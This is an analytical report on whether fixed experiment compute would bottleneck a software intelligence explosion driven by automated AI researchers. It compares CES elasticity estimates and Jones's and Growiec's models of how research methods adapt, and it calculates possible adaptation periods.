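# Can AI research methods adapt fast enough to avoid a compute bottleneck during a software intelligence explosion?

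## The dispute over short-run and long-run elasticity

AI progress comes from using more computing power or from improving the software, meaning the algorithms, training methods, data and code that turn computing power into capable systems. Until recently humans did nearly all the research behind better software, but AI systems now do a growing share of it. A *software intelligence explosion* could follow if AI systems took over that research and used it to build better AI systems, which would speed up the research again and again on a fixed stock of chips. This loop could run fast because it wouldn't require new factories or data centres. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider it possible that years of advances would fit into months or less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive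 Self-Improvement*, roughly estimate that the loop does not yet sustain itself. They calculate that a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by 15% for the loop to do so, and that each one-point gain has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents arrived.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a toy model to show how such a loop can accelerate or die out. The model starts with one automated researcher, an AI system that can do all the work of a human AI researcher. It writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two automated researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, because the easy ideas have gone, the two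 researchers finish it in a month and a half. Later doublings come faster still, and in the model efficiency reaches infinity at eight months. If the next doubling takes six papers instead, it needs three months and the one after it needs four and a half, so progress slows.

The researchers in the toy model only think and write, but real AI research also needs *experiment compute*, the computing power researchers use to test their ideas. This is separate from the computing power that trains the final product or runs the automated researchers. The other input is *cognitive labour*, the thinking, coding and planning done by humans or AI systems. In an explosion, cognitive labour multiplies while the number of chips stays roughly the same.

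For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked AI researchers to imagine that 30 digital copies replace each employee and that each copy thinks 30 times faster than a human. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers and one cluster of chips for experiments would then have 900 times as much cognitive labour. Code that took a month to write would be ready in a day. But the cluster would be the same size, so a test run that needed a week would still need a week, and the compute available per unit of labour would fall to 1/900 of what it was. If the laboratory kept testing every promising idea on the cluster, nearly all of the new labour would be waiting for compute. It could instead test ideas on much smaller models, stop bad runs early, or think much harder about which few runs to make. The two sides dispute how far such changes could go and how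 long the laboratory would need to find them.

### The formula and its ceiling

Economists have a standard way to describe how two inputs combine, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Tom Davidson applied it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is cognitive labour, each scaled to equal 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour at the start, and ρ sets how well one input can replace the other. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a firm that minimises its costs raises its ratio of labour to compute by σ percent. The inputs are complements when σ is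 below 1 (ρ negative), meaning that each is of little use without the other, and substitutes when σ is above 1.

Suppose K is fixed at 1, a is 0.5, and L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the labour term drops out of the bracket. Y then approaches 0.5^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ), which is the ceiling on the pace that unlimited cognitive labour can reach with fixed compute. At ρ = −0.4 the ceiling is 2^2.5, a little under 6 times today's pace. At ρ = −0.2 it is 2^5, or 32 times. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, Y = K^a × L^(1−a), which with these numbers is the square root of L and has no ceiling.

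| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | none |

The ceilings vary far more with ρ than the paces a laboratory would see during its first thousandfold increase in labour. After that increase, the paces for ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 differ by a factor of three. The gap becomes enormous only after labour grows by several more powers of ten.

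The weight on compute, a, deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. In the comments on the forum version of the note *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson defended a value of 0.5. He argued that laboratories pay very high salaries for talent and their researchers press for more chips, so neither input can be close to worthless at the margin. That argument supports an intermediate value, but a wide range of values would fit it. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put compute's share of research spending at AI companies at about two thirds. Raising a from 0.5 to 2/3 lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to under 8 at ρ = −0.2.

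*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a forum post, points out that CES is static, meaning that it relates inputs to output within a single period. In an explosion, each period's output changes the next period's inputs, so a modeller has to put the CES formula inside a second equation for how ideas accumulate.

### Epoch's argument from manufacturing

The best-known version of the sceptical case is Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. It appeared in *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. The newsletter's posts express their writers' views, not necessarily the group's. Epoch researchers had earlier estimated how fast software improves as research effort grows, and concluded that an explosion on fixed hardware was about as likely as not if effort were the only input.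 In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, they warned that this result would overstate the case for an explosion if experiments mattered a great deal.

Erdil and Barnett think that compute bottlenecks do matter. Among the fields of software that Epoch has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that growth in experiment compute contributes to software progress, though they grant that it cannot show how strongly compute and research labour complement each other. They know of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between the two in AI research, so they use Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. With a value like that, they write, the explosion would end before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

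In the CES formula, σ = 0.7 means ρ of about −0.43 and a ceiling near 5. Davidson rounds ρ to −0.4, gets 6, and is unsure how Epoch arrived at "less than an order of magnitude". Davidson's ceiling of 6 limits the speed of progress, while Epoch's tenfold limit applies to total progress. Deriving a limit on total progress from a limit on speed requires the further premise that ideas become harder to find. As long as adding labour speeds up research, it can make up for the growing difficulty. Once the pace reaches the ceiling, more labour adds nothing, and progress slows as the difficulty keeps growing. How much software improves before that happens depends on how quickly the difficulty grows, which the manufacturing figure doesn't measure.

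Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that their evidence is weak. They accept that AI research may be unusual in having an elasticity of 1 or more, and they claim only that an explosion should be considered unlikely by default.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson objects to applying the manufacturing estimate to AI at all. Economists estimate elasticities from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The data also cover increases in the number of workers, but not in their intelligence or speed of thought. Published estimates of ρ, as Davidson understands them, run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the pace of progress at between 2 and 100 times today's, however many superhuman researchers a laboratory had. Davidson finds a cap below 10 implausible and has doubts about one below 30, given how much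 such researchers could do with smaller experiments, better designs and more efficient code.

One of these objections raises the question of adaptation. Most estimates of the elasticity cover a short span, such as how next year's output responds to extra labour. Estimates over longer spans are higher, and Cobb-Douglas, in which σ is 1, fits long-run growth well. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because an influx of labour at first has too little capital to work with, and people later invent production methods that suit the new mix. So AI research may have two elasticities. The *short-run elasticity* applies while research methods stay the same, and the *long-run elasticity* applies once laboratories have found and adopted methods that suit abundant labour and scarce compute. The *adaptation period* is the time from when the mix of labour and compute changes to when laboratories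 use those methods.

In the economy at large, adapting takes years or decades. Davidson argues that in an automated laboratory, millions of fast-thinking AI systems would do the adapting, and they might reorganise research in "days or weeks". An observer would then hardly notice the short run and would see a ρ close to 0.

Davidson offers "days or weeks" as a possibility, without a calculation, in what Forethought labels a rough research note. He ranks the long-run argument near the bottom of his list of objections by importance. The objection he ranks highest, which is related, is that AI can improve by many routes, including extrapolation from small runs, better experimental design, and software that lets an existing model use tools or check its own work. Laboratories will shift to whichever route needs the least compute, so a compute shortage stops progress only if it blocks every route.

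A sceptic has a good answer to part of this, which is that perhaps only near-frontier experiments, those that use, say, 1% as much compute as the largest training runs, teach anything reliable. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given experiment, but near-frontier experiments grow with the models, so the number that a fixed cluster can run stays the same. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite results depending on whether they counted raw compute or experiments of this size. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. That would be strong evidence if the premise is right, but another participant in the forum discussion pointed out that a single company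 may well have kept up its number of such experiments by spending more, and Davidson conceded some doubt.

Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, so compute would become a bottleneck only in the late stages. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute rises by at least five orders of magnitude within a year without new hardware. Effective compute counts both the chips and the efficiency of the software that runs on them. It has lately grown about tenfold a year, according to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, so five orders of magnitude is roughly five years of progress at that rate.

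### Two durations

The dispute over the elasticity is largely about time. Suppose research methods take time T_A to adapt, and the explosion would take time T_E if laboratories had suitable methods from the first day. If T_A is much shorter than T_E, the short-run elasticity hardly matters and compute causes only a brief delay. If T_A is longer than T_E, the short-run ceiling applies throughout the period when a fast takeoff would have happened.

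How much an adaptation period matters depends on how long the explosion lasts. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at recent estimates of the returns to AI research and with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. In a faster scenario from Forethought, software capacity first doubles in one month, and each later doubling takes 63% as long as the one before (19 days, then 12, then 7.6), so the whole series takes less than three months. A three-week adaptation period would matter little in either case, and a three-year period would outlast both explosions. A six-month period would take up about a third of the slower explosion and outlast the faster one.

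Software would keep improving while the laboratory adapted. Epoch's figure for software progress is three- to fourfold a year. At the ceiling for ρ = −0.4, progress would be a little under six times as fast, which would yield about three orders of magnitude in a year if ideas did not get harder to find. That is a hundredfold short of the five orders of magnitude in Davidson's forecast. To reach five, the laboratory would have to get past the short-run ceiling with a good part of the year left.

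Quick adaptation is also not enough. The long-run elasticity could be below 1, so that new methods raise the limit compute sets on progress without removing it. Even at exactly 1, scarce compute slows progress. In the Cobb-Douglas case, Ho and Whitfill find that if compute has two thirds of the weight, increasing labour alone gives only a third of the usual returns, and all their estimates then fall below the level at which progress feeds on itself. This penalty disappears if better software reduces the compute needed for the necessary experiments as fast as it increases the number of researchers, which depends on whether those experiments must be near the frontier.

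### Who holds the slow view

The sceptics have not given a figure in years to set against Davidson's "days or weeks". Erdil and Barnett treat the elasticity as a fixed property of AI research, and their post gives no adaptation period. The phrase "years or decades" is Davidson's own, for the pace that automated researchers would beat. The view that adaptation would be too slow is therefore a reconstruction. Anyone who accepts that elasticities rise with time but still applies the manufacturing figure to a year-long explosion is assuming that research methods would change little within that year. Erdil and Barnett might deny assuming this and say instead that the elasticity in AI research stays below 1 however long laboratories have to adapt, in which case the length of the adaptation period would not matter to their argument.

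Some published work makes points that could support the view that research methods adapt slowly, though in passages about other matters. Ho and Whitfill object to models in which a sudden increase in researchers produces instant progress, because people still have to run experiments and wait for them to finish, and some innovations can only come after others. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence on how far such slow processes would hold an explosion back. If a laboratory has to confirm each new research method with a large training run before relying on it, three or four rounds of revision would fill a year, however fast its researchers think. If small runs can distinguish good methods from bad ones, the same revisions could take days.

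## Why substitution becomes easier with time

A haulage company buying its first trucks can choose how much capital to use per driver. In an example from *A New Class of Production Functions* (Growiec, 2006), a company with plenty of capital and few drivers should buy large, heavy trucks, while one with plenty of drivers should buy small, fast ones. Once the company owns a fleet, it has much less choice. If it suddenly doubles its number of drivers, the new drivers have nothing to drive until it trades its trucks for more, smaller ones.

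Economists call models with this feature putty-clay models. A firm can choose the ratio of capital to labour while it is planning a machine, when the ratio is like soft putty, but can't change it once the machine is built, when the ratio is like fired clay. *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions* (Jones, 2003) cites models by Caballero and Hammour and by Gilchrist and Williams, in which a finished machine works only with a set number of workers. An economy full of old machines therefore has a low elasticity of substitution in the short run, which rises as firms replace them with machines built for the new ratio. Replacement can be slow. If 5% of machines wear out each year, the rate in Jones's simulations, about half of the original stock is still running after 13 years.

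The research capital of an AI laboratory is its chips, which have little of this rigidity. The same cluster can run one enormous experiment or thousands of tiny ones, for ten researchers or ten thousand. The rigidity in a laboratory is mostly in what people have built around the chips. The code base suits human programmers, and the experiment pipeline (the software that queues, launches and records test runs) may depend on a person looking at each result. Teams are small enough to coordinate by talking. Researchers also design experiments on the assumption that their own time is expensive. They often run an idea to see whether it works, because two weeks of careful analysis would cost more than the run.

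When labour is abundant, it makes more sense to use extra analysis to save compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives the example of using small runs to improve the design of a larger experiment before it starts. In his note for Forethought, Davidson argues that manufacturing offers fewer such opportunities, since a washing-machine factory has no clear equivalent of a smaller-scale experiment.

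A laboratory could change its code, pipeline and habits without waiting for its chips to wear out, and most of the work would be cognitive labour, which it would have in excess. But putty-clay models assume that a firm knows how to build a machine for any mix of labour and capital it wants. Nobody has yet run a laboratory with a thousand times today's labour per chip, so some of the methods still have to be found.

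### Methods that suit one mix

Jones's 2003 paper contains a production function in which the method itself can change:

Y = [w(K/K*)^ρ + (1 − w)(L/L*)^ρ]^(1/ρ) × (K*)^w × (A*L*)^(1 − w), with ρ below 0

K and L are the capital and labour in use, and w is the weight on capital. K* and L* are the amounts of capital and labour the current method is designed for, and A* is the method's productivity. The part in square brackets is the CES formula again, with each input measured relative to the amount the method is designed for. If K = K* and L = L*, this part equals 1 and output is the Cobb-Douglas term on the right. At any other ratio of capital to labour, output is lower than it would be with a method designed for that ratio.

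Suppose that a laboratory starts with every quantity equal to 1, that w is 0.5 and ρ is −0.4, and that labour then rises to 1,000 while compute stays at 1. The pace of progress depends on how far the methods have caught up:

| Labour that methods suit (L*) | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (methods unchanged) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 12 | 18 |
| 100 | 24 | 57 |
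| 1,000 (fully adapted) | 32 | 179 |

Each change of method raises the maximum pace of research, and the laboratory gains most of the benefit before it has finished adapting. Methods suited to only 100 times the original amount of labour already give more than three quarters of the pace it will reach once it has fully adapted.

The function does not determine how long it takes to get from the first row to the last. Jones treats K* and L* as parameters of the method in use. He supposes that the ratio K*/L* rises in the long run but gives no equation for how it changes. He adds that nothing in the paper requires this account to be true and that he would equally accept the putty-clay one.

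He also calls setting the long-run elasticity at exactly one "somewhat arbitrary." He wanted that value to fit evidence from national economies. Income per person in the United States had grown for 125 years with no trend in the growth rate, while equipment kept getting cheaper. In standard growth theory, both facts can hold only if the production function is Cobb-Douglas, which has an elasticity of one. Yet most estimates of the elasticity were below one, and capital's share of income, which Cobb-Douglas holds constant, had risen from about 0.32 to 0.40 in France, Germany, Italy and Spain since the early 1980s. An elasticity that is low in the short run and one in the long run reconciles these facts.

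### Recipes drawn at random

Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, a working paper that he published in 2005, derives the value of one from a model of how firms discover methods. Each method is a rigid recipe:

Y = min(bK, aL)

Here b is the recipe's output per unit of capital, and a is its output per unit of labour (a no longer stands for the weight on compute). The recipe's own elasticity of substitution is zero, so if it has enough capital for 2 units of output and enough labour for 1,000, it produces 2.

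Research discovers recipes by drawing pairs of a and b at random. Jones assumes that the two numbers are independent of each other and that each follows a Pareto distribution:

Prob(a_i > a) = (γ_a/a)^α and Prob(b_i > b) = (γ_b/b)^β

The constants γ_a and γ_b are the lowest possible values, and larger exponents α and β make high values rarer. Jones explains the Pareto distribution by comparing incomes with heights. If someone earns more than the highest income found so far, the chance that they beat it by at least 5% is the same whether that record is $240,000 or much more. With heights, that chance shrinks as the record rises, because nobody is ten feet tall.

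A recipe produces more than some amount y only if its capital and its labour both allow it, so b must exceed y/K and a must exceed y/L. Because the draws are independent, the two probabilities multiply:

Prob(Y_i > y) = γK^β L^α y^−(α + β), where γ = γ_a^α γ_b^β

Let N be the total number of research attempts so far, each of which yields one recipe on average. If the number of recipes follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that none of them produces more than y is e raised to the power −N × Prob(Y_i > y). The expected output of the best recipe is then

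E[Y] = μ(γNK^β L^α)^(1/(α + β))

where μ is a constant. The exponents on K and L are β/(α + β) and α/(α + β), which add up to one, so this is a Cobb-Douglas function. A firm that can choose among many rigid recipes has an elasticity of one even though each recipe has an elasticity of zero.

With equal exponents, a thousandfold increase in labour again multiplies output by 32. The laboratory gets this increase by switching to a recipe that produces 32 times as much from each unit of compute and about a thirtieth as much from each unit of labour. Jones tested the result on recipes that allow some substitution, with an elasticity of 0.5. Across 1,000 simulated cases with about 500 recipes each, the estimated exponent on capital was 0.325, compared with a predicted value of one third.

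### Recipes tried, not years passed

Time does not appear in the derivation. Jones distinguishes between the "local" function of one recipe and the "global" function of all known recipes, and contrasts this distinction with the short run and long run of putty-clay models. A firm could adapt at once if it had already discovered a wide range of recipes, but might wait indefinitely if it had tried only a few.

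The number of recipes matters because any collection of recipes suits only some mixes of inputs. With K units of compute, no recipe can produce more than K times the highest b found so far. Once there is enough labour to reach that limit, more labour adds no output, and the Cobb-Douglas formula no longer applies. Jones's simulations do not test this case, because he picks capital-labour ratios within the range that the simulated recipes suit.

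More research raises the limit. Under the Pareto assumption, the highest b among N recipes is typically around γ_b × N^(1/β). Suppose that no known recipe makes better use of compute than the current one, and that labour is so plentiful that almost any recipe's need for it can be met. To find a recipe that gets 32 times as much from compute, the laboratory would need about 32^β times as many recipes. Jones reports that studies of patent values and scientific productivity typically find exponents between 0.5 and 1.5, which would mean about 6 to 180 times as many. With β at 2.5, as in his simulations, the laboratory would need more than 5,000 times as many.

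How long such a search takes depends on what each attempt requires. Jones assumes that N, the number of recipes, grows at a constant rate. In his simulation the rate is 10% a year, which takes the economy from 50 recipes to more than a million in a century. He suggests that this growth could come from a rule in which the number of new attempts depends on the number of researchers and the attempts already made, but not on capital. If the search for AI research methods worked this way, automated researchers would speed it up and a shortage of compute would not slow it down. But a laboratory probably has to try a new method on some real experiments to find out whether it works, in which case each attempt uses compute as well as labour.

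Jones also assumes that researchers search blindly and find recipes with any combination of a and b. Researchers who know that compute is scarce can look specifically for recipes with a high b, so their search can be faster than the one he models.

### Whether good recipes ever run out

The Pareto assumption has some support. Jones cites Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel, who found that a Pareto distribution fits the value of German and American patents above a high threshold, though a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner upper tail, fits the whole range better. Patent values are only indirect evidence, since the assumption is about the distributions of a and b. Jones also relies on Kortum's result that growth from random draws of ideas can stay at a constant exponential rate only if the upper tail of the distribution is Pareto. With thinner tails, growth fades towards zero. This is a good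 reason to assume Pareto tails for an economy that has grown steadily for more than a century, but a much weaker one for AI research methods, which have no comparable record and which matter here because progress might accelerate.

In this model, sceptics of an explosion think b is more like height than income, because they expect that ideas will eventually need compute-intensive tests, however clever the researchers are. If every useful finding takes some minimum amount of compute, b has a maximum, and the pace of progress has a permanent ceiling that further search can't lift. Davidson answers with a thought experiment that he credits to Ryan Greenblatt. An unlimited number of automated researchers could do the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads, and so simulate an experiment without using the cluster. Davidson grants that this is infeasible in practice. The thought experiment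 shows that labour could replace compute in principle, although automated researchers themselves need chips to think. It gives no reason to expect that a laboratory with a thousand times its present labour would find recipes anywhere near that extreme.

### If the two draws are related

The elasticity of one also depends on the independence of a and b, for which Growiec's working paper finds no justification in Jones's work. In the published version, Growiec, in *A new class of production functions*, keeps the Pareto distributions and lets the draws depend on each other, with a parameter δ for the strength of the link. At δ = 0 they are independent. If δ is positive, recipes that make good use of capital tend to make good use of labour too. For rigid recipes with equal exponents (α = β), the best available choice gives a CES function with

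σ = 1/(1 + αδ)

If a and b are independent, σ = 1, as in Jones's model, and any positive link between them makes σ smaller. The manufacturing estimate of 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett use would require αδ to be about 0.43. With α at 5, the value in Jones's simulations, δ would be only 0.09, or a rank correlation between a and b of about 0.04. Such a weak link would be very hard to detect, yet it would keep the elasticity at 0.7 even after a firm had chosen the best method for its mix of inputs. More research would still raise both the ceiling and the output at every mix.

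A positive link between labour savings and compute savings makes substitution harder, because the search then finds many recipes that save both inputs but few that save a great deal of compute by using a lot of labour. It is easy to think of research methods that suggest either kind of link. A cleaner code base saves researchers' time and also prevents wasted runs, which suggests a positive link. The link looks negative for methods such as spending a thousand hours of thought on the design of one experiment, which saves compute but uses more labour.

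A negative link between the two draws pushes the elasticity above one, which seems to be the best case for an explosion. But in Growiec's model it also limits how far the search can go. Eventually every recipe that improves on one input must be worse on the other, so the chance of finding one that is better on both falls to zero. Growiec knows of no evidence on how the draws are related in the economy as a whole, so even the sign of δ is a guess.

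### Choosing among known technologies

Jones's firms switch to a better recipe as soon as they find it, at no cost. León-Ledesma and Satchi (2018), in *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth*, leave out discovery and study the switch. Their firms already know a whole frontier of technologies, along which a higher efficiency of capital means a lower efficiency of labour. One of their examples is a customer-support firm that moves from telephones to a website, where capital contributes relatively more. If σ_SR is the firm's short-run elasticity, its long-run elasticity, after it has moved to the best point on the frontier for its new circumstances, is

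σ_LR = σ_SR + (1 − σ_SR)² / (1 − σ_SR − η)

where η measures the curvature of the frontier on logarithmic scales. It is zero for a straight line and negative for a frontier that bulges outwards, which means that each further gain in the efficiency of one input costs more of the other. As long as the firm has a best choice somewhere between the two extremes of the frontier, the fraction is positive and the long-run elasticity is higher than the short-run one. This is the most secure result in the theory, because it holds for frontiers of many shapes.

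How much the elasticity rises in the long run depends on the shape of the frontier. If the short-run elasticity is 0.7, a straight frontier raises it to exactly 1. A frontier that bulges outwards raises it less, to 0.85 when η is −0.3 and only 0.77 when η is −1. Growiec's positive link between a and b produces a frontier of this kind. León-Ledesma and Satchi choose the straight line for their main application because, like Jones, they want a model that is consistent with steady growth and stable shares of income. They also note later work by Growiec in which draws from a different distribution, the Weibull, give a long-run CES function instead of Cobb-Douglas.

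For AI research, the theory supports the claim that adaptation will weaken the compute bottleneck, but it leaves open whether the bottleneck will disappear. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.85 and equal weights, progress could still be no faster than about 50 times today's pace.

To make the change gradual, León-Ledesma and Satchi assume that a firm loses some output whenever it alters its technology. This loss is negligible for small changes but grows disproportionately with their size, so firms spread the change over many periods. The size of the loss determines how fast firms adapt, but the theory does not specify how large it is.

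## How long adaptation would take with automated researchers

In León-Ledesma and Satchi's model, firms choose a new technology from a range they already know. An AI laboratory whose labour had just grown a thousandfold would first have to research which methods suit that much labour. Davidson thinks adaptation could take days or weeks because automated researchers would do this research, but they would have to do it on the same cluster that had become too small for their other work.

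Neither Davidson nor Jones calculates how long the search would take. The two calculations below are original to this report. They apply Jones's models to an AI laboratory, and most of the numbers are assumptions, chosen to show what the answer depends on.

### How much searching a thousandfold increase needs

In Jones's recipe model, a larger β makes compute-saving recipes rarer. If the worst recipe gets one unit of output from each unit of compute or labour, the best of N recipes typically gets about N^(1/β) from each unit of compute, so a laboratory with K units of compute and plenty of labour produces about K × N^(1/β). This is the median case, because the average is infinite when β is 1 or less. No recipe needs more than one unit of labour per unit of output, so labour beyond K × N^(1/β) units adds no output. To make full use of M times as much labour with the same compute, the laboratory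 has to raise N^(1/β) by a factor of M, which means trying M^β times as many recipes.

Suppose that the laboratory's methods can only just absorb the labour it has today, and that trying all the recipes found so far would take T0 years at today's rate. If M times the labour makes the search M^θ times as fast, full adaptation takes

T = T0 × (M^β − 1) / M^θ

The exponent θ is 1 if the search needs only thinking and 0 if it depends entirely on compute. With M = 1,000, T0 = 10 years and β = 0.7, the laboratory has to try about 126 times as many recipes as before. The search takes 15 months if θ is 1 and 79 years if θ is 0.4.

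Full adaptation is a demanding target, though. A search that long would also find recipes that get a thousand times as much from the cluster, so research would go a thousand times as fast. Smaller gains come much earlier:

| Pace of research, compared with the start | Recipes tried, compared with the start | Time if θ = 1 | Time if θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 4.3 times | 12 days | 2.1 years |
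| 32 times | 11 times | 5 weeks | 6.5 years |
| 1,000 times | 126 times | 15 months | 79 years |

Ten years is probably too long for T0. The number of AI researchers has grown quickly, so much of the searching is recent, and today's staff could repeat all of it in less time than it took. If search effort has grown at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year, Ho and Whitfill's figure for OpenAI's staff, T0 is 1/0.85, or about 1.2 years. All the times in the table then shrink by a factor of 8.5. If θ is 1, an eightfold pace takes a day or two and full adaptation takes eight weeks. If θ is 0.4, they take three months and nine years.

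The result is even more sensitive to β, for which Jones's sources suggest a range from 0.5 to 1.5. With T0 back at ten years and θ at 1, full adaptation takes less than four months at β = 0.5, ten years at β = 1 and more than 300 years at β = 1.5. When M is large, T is roughly T0 × M^(β − θ). A bigger influx of labour therefore slows adaptation if β is larger than θ, but speeds it up if θ is larger, because the newcomers then increase the rate of searching by more than they increase the amount of searching needed. The range for β does not come from AI research, so even the sign of β − θ is uncertain.

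Some features of the model make adaptation look slower than it would be. Jones's recipes are rigid, so new labour achieves nothing until someone finds a better recipe. If methods were somewhat flexible, with an elasticity of 0.7, research would go almost five times as fast from the first day, and an eightfold pace would be much closer.

Jones's researchers also search blindly. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) describes generating hypotheses as prediction over a vast space of possible combinations. Scientists have traditionally used theory or intuition to decide where in that space to look, and they increasingly use AI. If good predictions let a laboratory skip nine out of ten recipes without missing the best ones, adaptation would take a tenth of the time. The 15 months would become six or seven weeks, and the 79 years about eight years.

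However, the formula leaves out the time needed to put a new method into use. In Jones's 2003 simulation, output jumps whenever the economy switches to a new technique. Adaptation in a laboratory might also come in jumps, probably only a few. When numbers are drawn at random, the expected number of new record highs equals the natural logarithm of the factor by which the number of draws increases. Trying 126 times as many recipes therefore produces about five records, and trying 4.3 times as many produces one or two. If the laboratory needed three months to build and confirm each new method, five switches in a row would take 15 months however fast the search went, though it could save time by skipping some of them.

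### Labour that keeps growing

This section has so far assumed that research labour jumps once and then stays the same. In an explosion it would keep growing, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more automated researchers. Methods that suit one month's labour may therefore be out of date the next month. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these efficiency gains to population growth. Without them, the number of automated researchers would be fixed, and in the standard growth model a fixed population cannot sustain exponential growth.

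Suppose that a laboratory's labour L grows at a continuous rate g, and that its current methods suit an amount of labour L*. The gap ln(L/L*) measures how far methods have fallen behind. Growth in labour widens the gap by g a year, and adaptation narrows it by λ times its current size a year, so the gap settles at g/λ, where the two rates are equal. Methods then suit the amount of labour that the laboratory had 1/λ years earlier.

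The table applies this to Jones's 2003 production function, with equal weights, ρ = −0.4, fixed compute, and labour that doubles every month. After a year, research would be 64 times as fast with fully adapted methods and 5.2 times as fast with unchanged methods.

| λ, per year | How far methods lag behind labour | Pace after one year | Share of the fully adapted pace once the gap has settled |
|---|---|---|---|
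| 12 | 1 month | 62 | 98% |
| 4 | 3 months | 52 | 81% |
| 2 | 6 months | 35 | 46% |
| 1 | 1 year | 20 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 12 | 0.1% |

A laboratory whose methods lag by a month loses about 2% of its output. If they lag by two years, it eventually uses methods designed for a sixteen-millionth of its current labour, and its research output is within 1% of the maximum those methods allow. That maximum keeps rising as the methods improve, but each increase comes about two years late.

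Labour in a laboratory this badly adapted would not keep doubling every month for two years, because its growth comes from software progress and would slow as research approached the ceiling. Methods would then have a chance to catch up. Labour could also double faster than once a month. In Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion, recent software progress has been equivalent to doubling labour every three months, and full automation makes progress eight times as fast in the median case, so labour would at first double every 11 days. At that rate, even a laboratory with λ = 12 would lose about 15% of its output.

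A constant λ is also a generous assumption, because it means that methods improve faster the further behind they are, however large the gap. The recipe model doesn't support this. If the speed of the search rises with L^θ, the number of recipes tried eventually grows at rate θg, and the labour those recipes can absorb grows at rate θg/β. Methods keep up only if θ is at least as large as β. At β = 0.7 and θ = 0.4, the labour that the laboratory's methods can absorb doubles four times for every seven doublings of its actual labour, and the gap widens for as long as labour grows.

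### Whether the search needs compute

Some of the work of adapting a laboratory is almost entirely thinking. Automated researchers could rewrite the code base to suit programmers who work a hundred times as fast, or redesign the queue that allocates the cluster's compute, and check most of the result with tests that use little compute. For such work θ could be near 1.

Finding out which research methods work best is harder. One experiment can show whether an idea is good, but a laboratory needs many experiments to judge a method for choosing ideas. For example, to test whether a thousand hours of planning makes an experiment more informative, it has to run one set of experiments with the extra planning and another without it, then compare what it learned from each. If the benefit is small or varies between fields, the sets have to be large. Searching for better methods this way could use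 more compute per unit of labour than ordinary research does.

If the search for methods is like the rest of software research, Forethought's simplest estimate implies that θ is about 0.4. In its scenario, labour increases 900-fold because there are 30 copies of each researcher and each copy thinks 30 times faster. The copies speed up progress by a factor of only 2.8, because many of them duplicate each other's work or wait for compute. The faster thinking multiplies this by 5.5, for a total speed-up of about 15, or 900^0.4. Forethought's full range for the speed-up is 2 to 32, with a median of 8, which corresponds to θ from 0.1 to 0.5, with a median of 0.3. All these figures assume an elasticity of one, so θ might be lower in a laboratory that had not yet adapted.

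This suggests that adaptation would be slow, but it leaves out a feedback effect. A method that gets more from each unit of compute also reduces the compute needed to find the next one. Suppose the search depends entirely on compute at first and then speeds up in proportion to the output of the best recipe. Full adaptation then takes T0 × β/(1 − β) × (1 − M^(β − 1)) when β is below 1. At β = 0.7, this is 20 years if T0 is ten years, compared with more than 1,200 years without the feedback. If T0 is 1.2 years, it is 2.4 years. For either value of T0, more than half of the adaptation time passes before research reaches eight times its original pace. A laboratory short of compute would therefore adapt slowly at first and quickly at the end, so a few early improvements, perhaps made before full automation, could save much of the time.

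Greenblatt's idea of simulating neural networks by thought alone would make the compute shortage worse on a fixed number of chips. A language model uses roughly two operations per active parameter to write each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 100 billion active parameters would therefore use about 200 billion operations to write one digit of a multiplication that a chip can do in one operation.

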